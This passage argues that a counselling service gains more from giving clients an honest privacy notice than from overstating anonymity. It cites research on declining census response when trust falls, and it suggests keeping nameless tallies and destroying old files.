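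Overstating the guarantee may not even produce better statistics in the long run. Cummings and Sarathy note that when people lose confidence in the Census Bureau's promises, fewer of them respond and errors grow, especially for some groups. They cite victims of domestic violence as an example of people who hesitate to answer. A counselling service depends on the same people, and they talk to one another. If one client learns in court that her "anonymous" file has her name on it, the service could lose more records than it would have lost by giving clients a frank notice.

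The service can also make its notice to clients less alarming and still truthful if it counts from a tally without names and destroys old files. The notice can then list one fewer reader and give a date after which there will be no file to steal.
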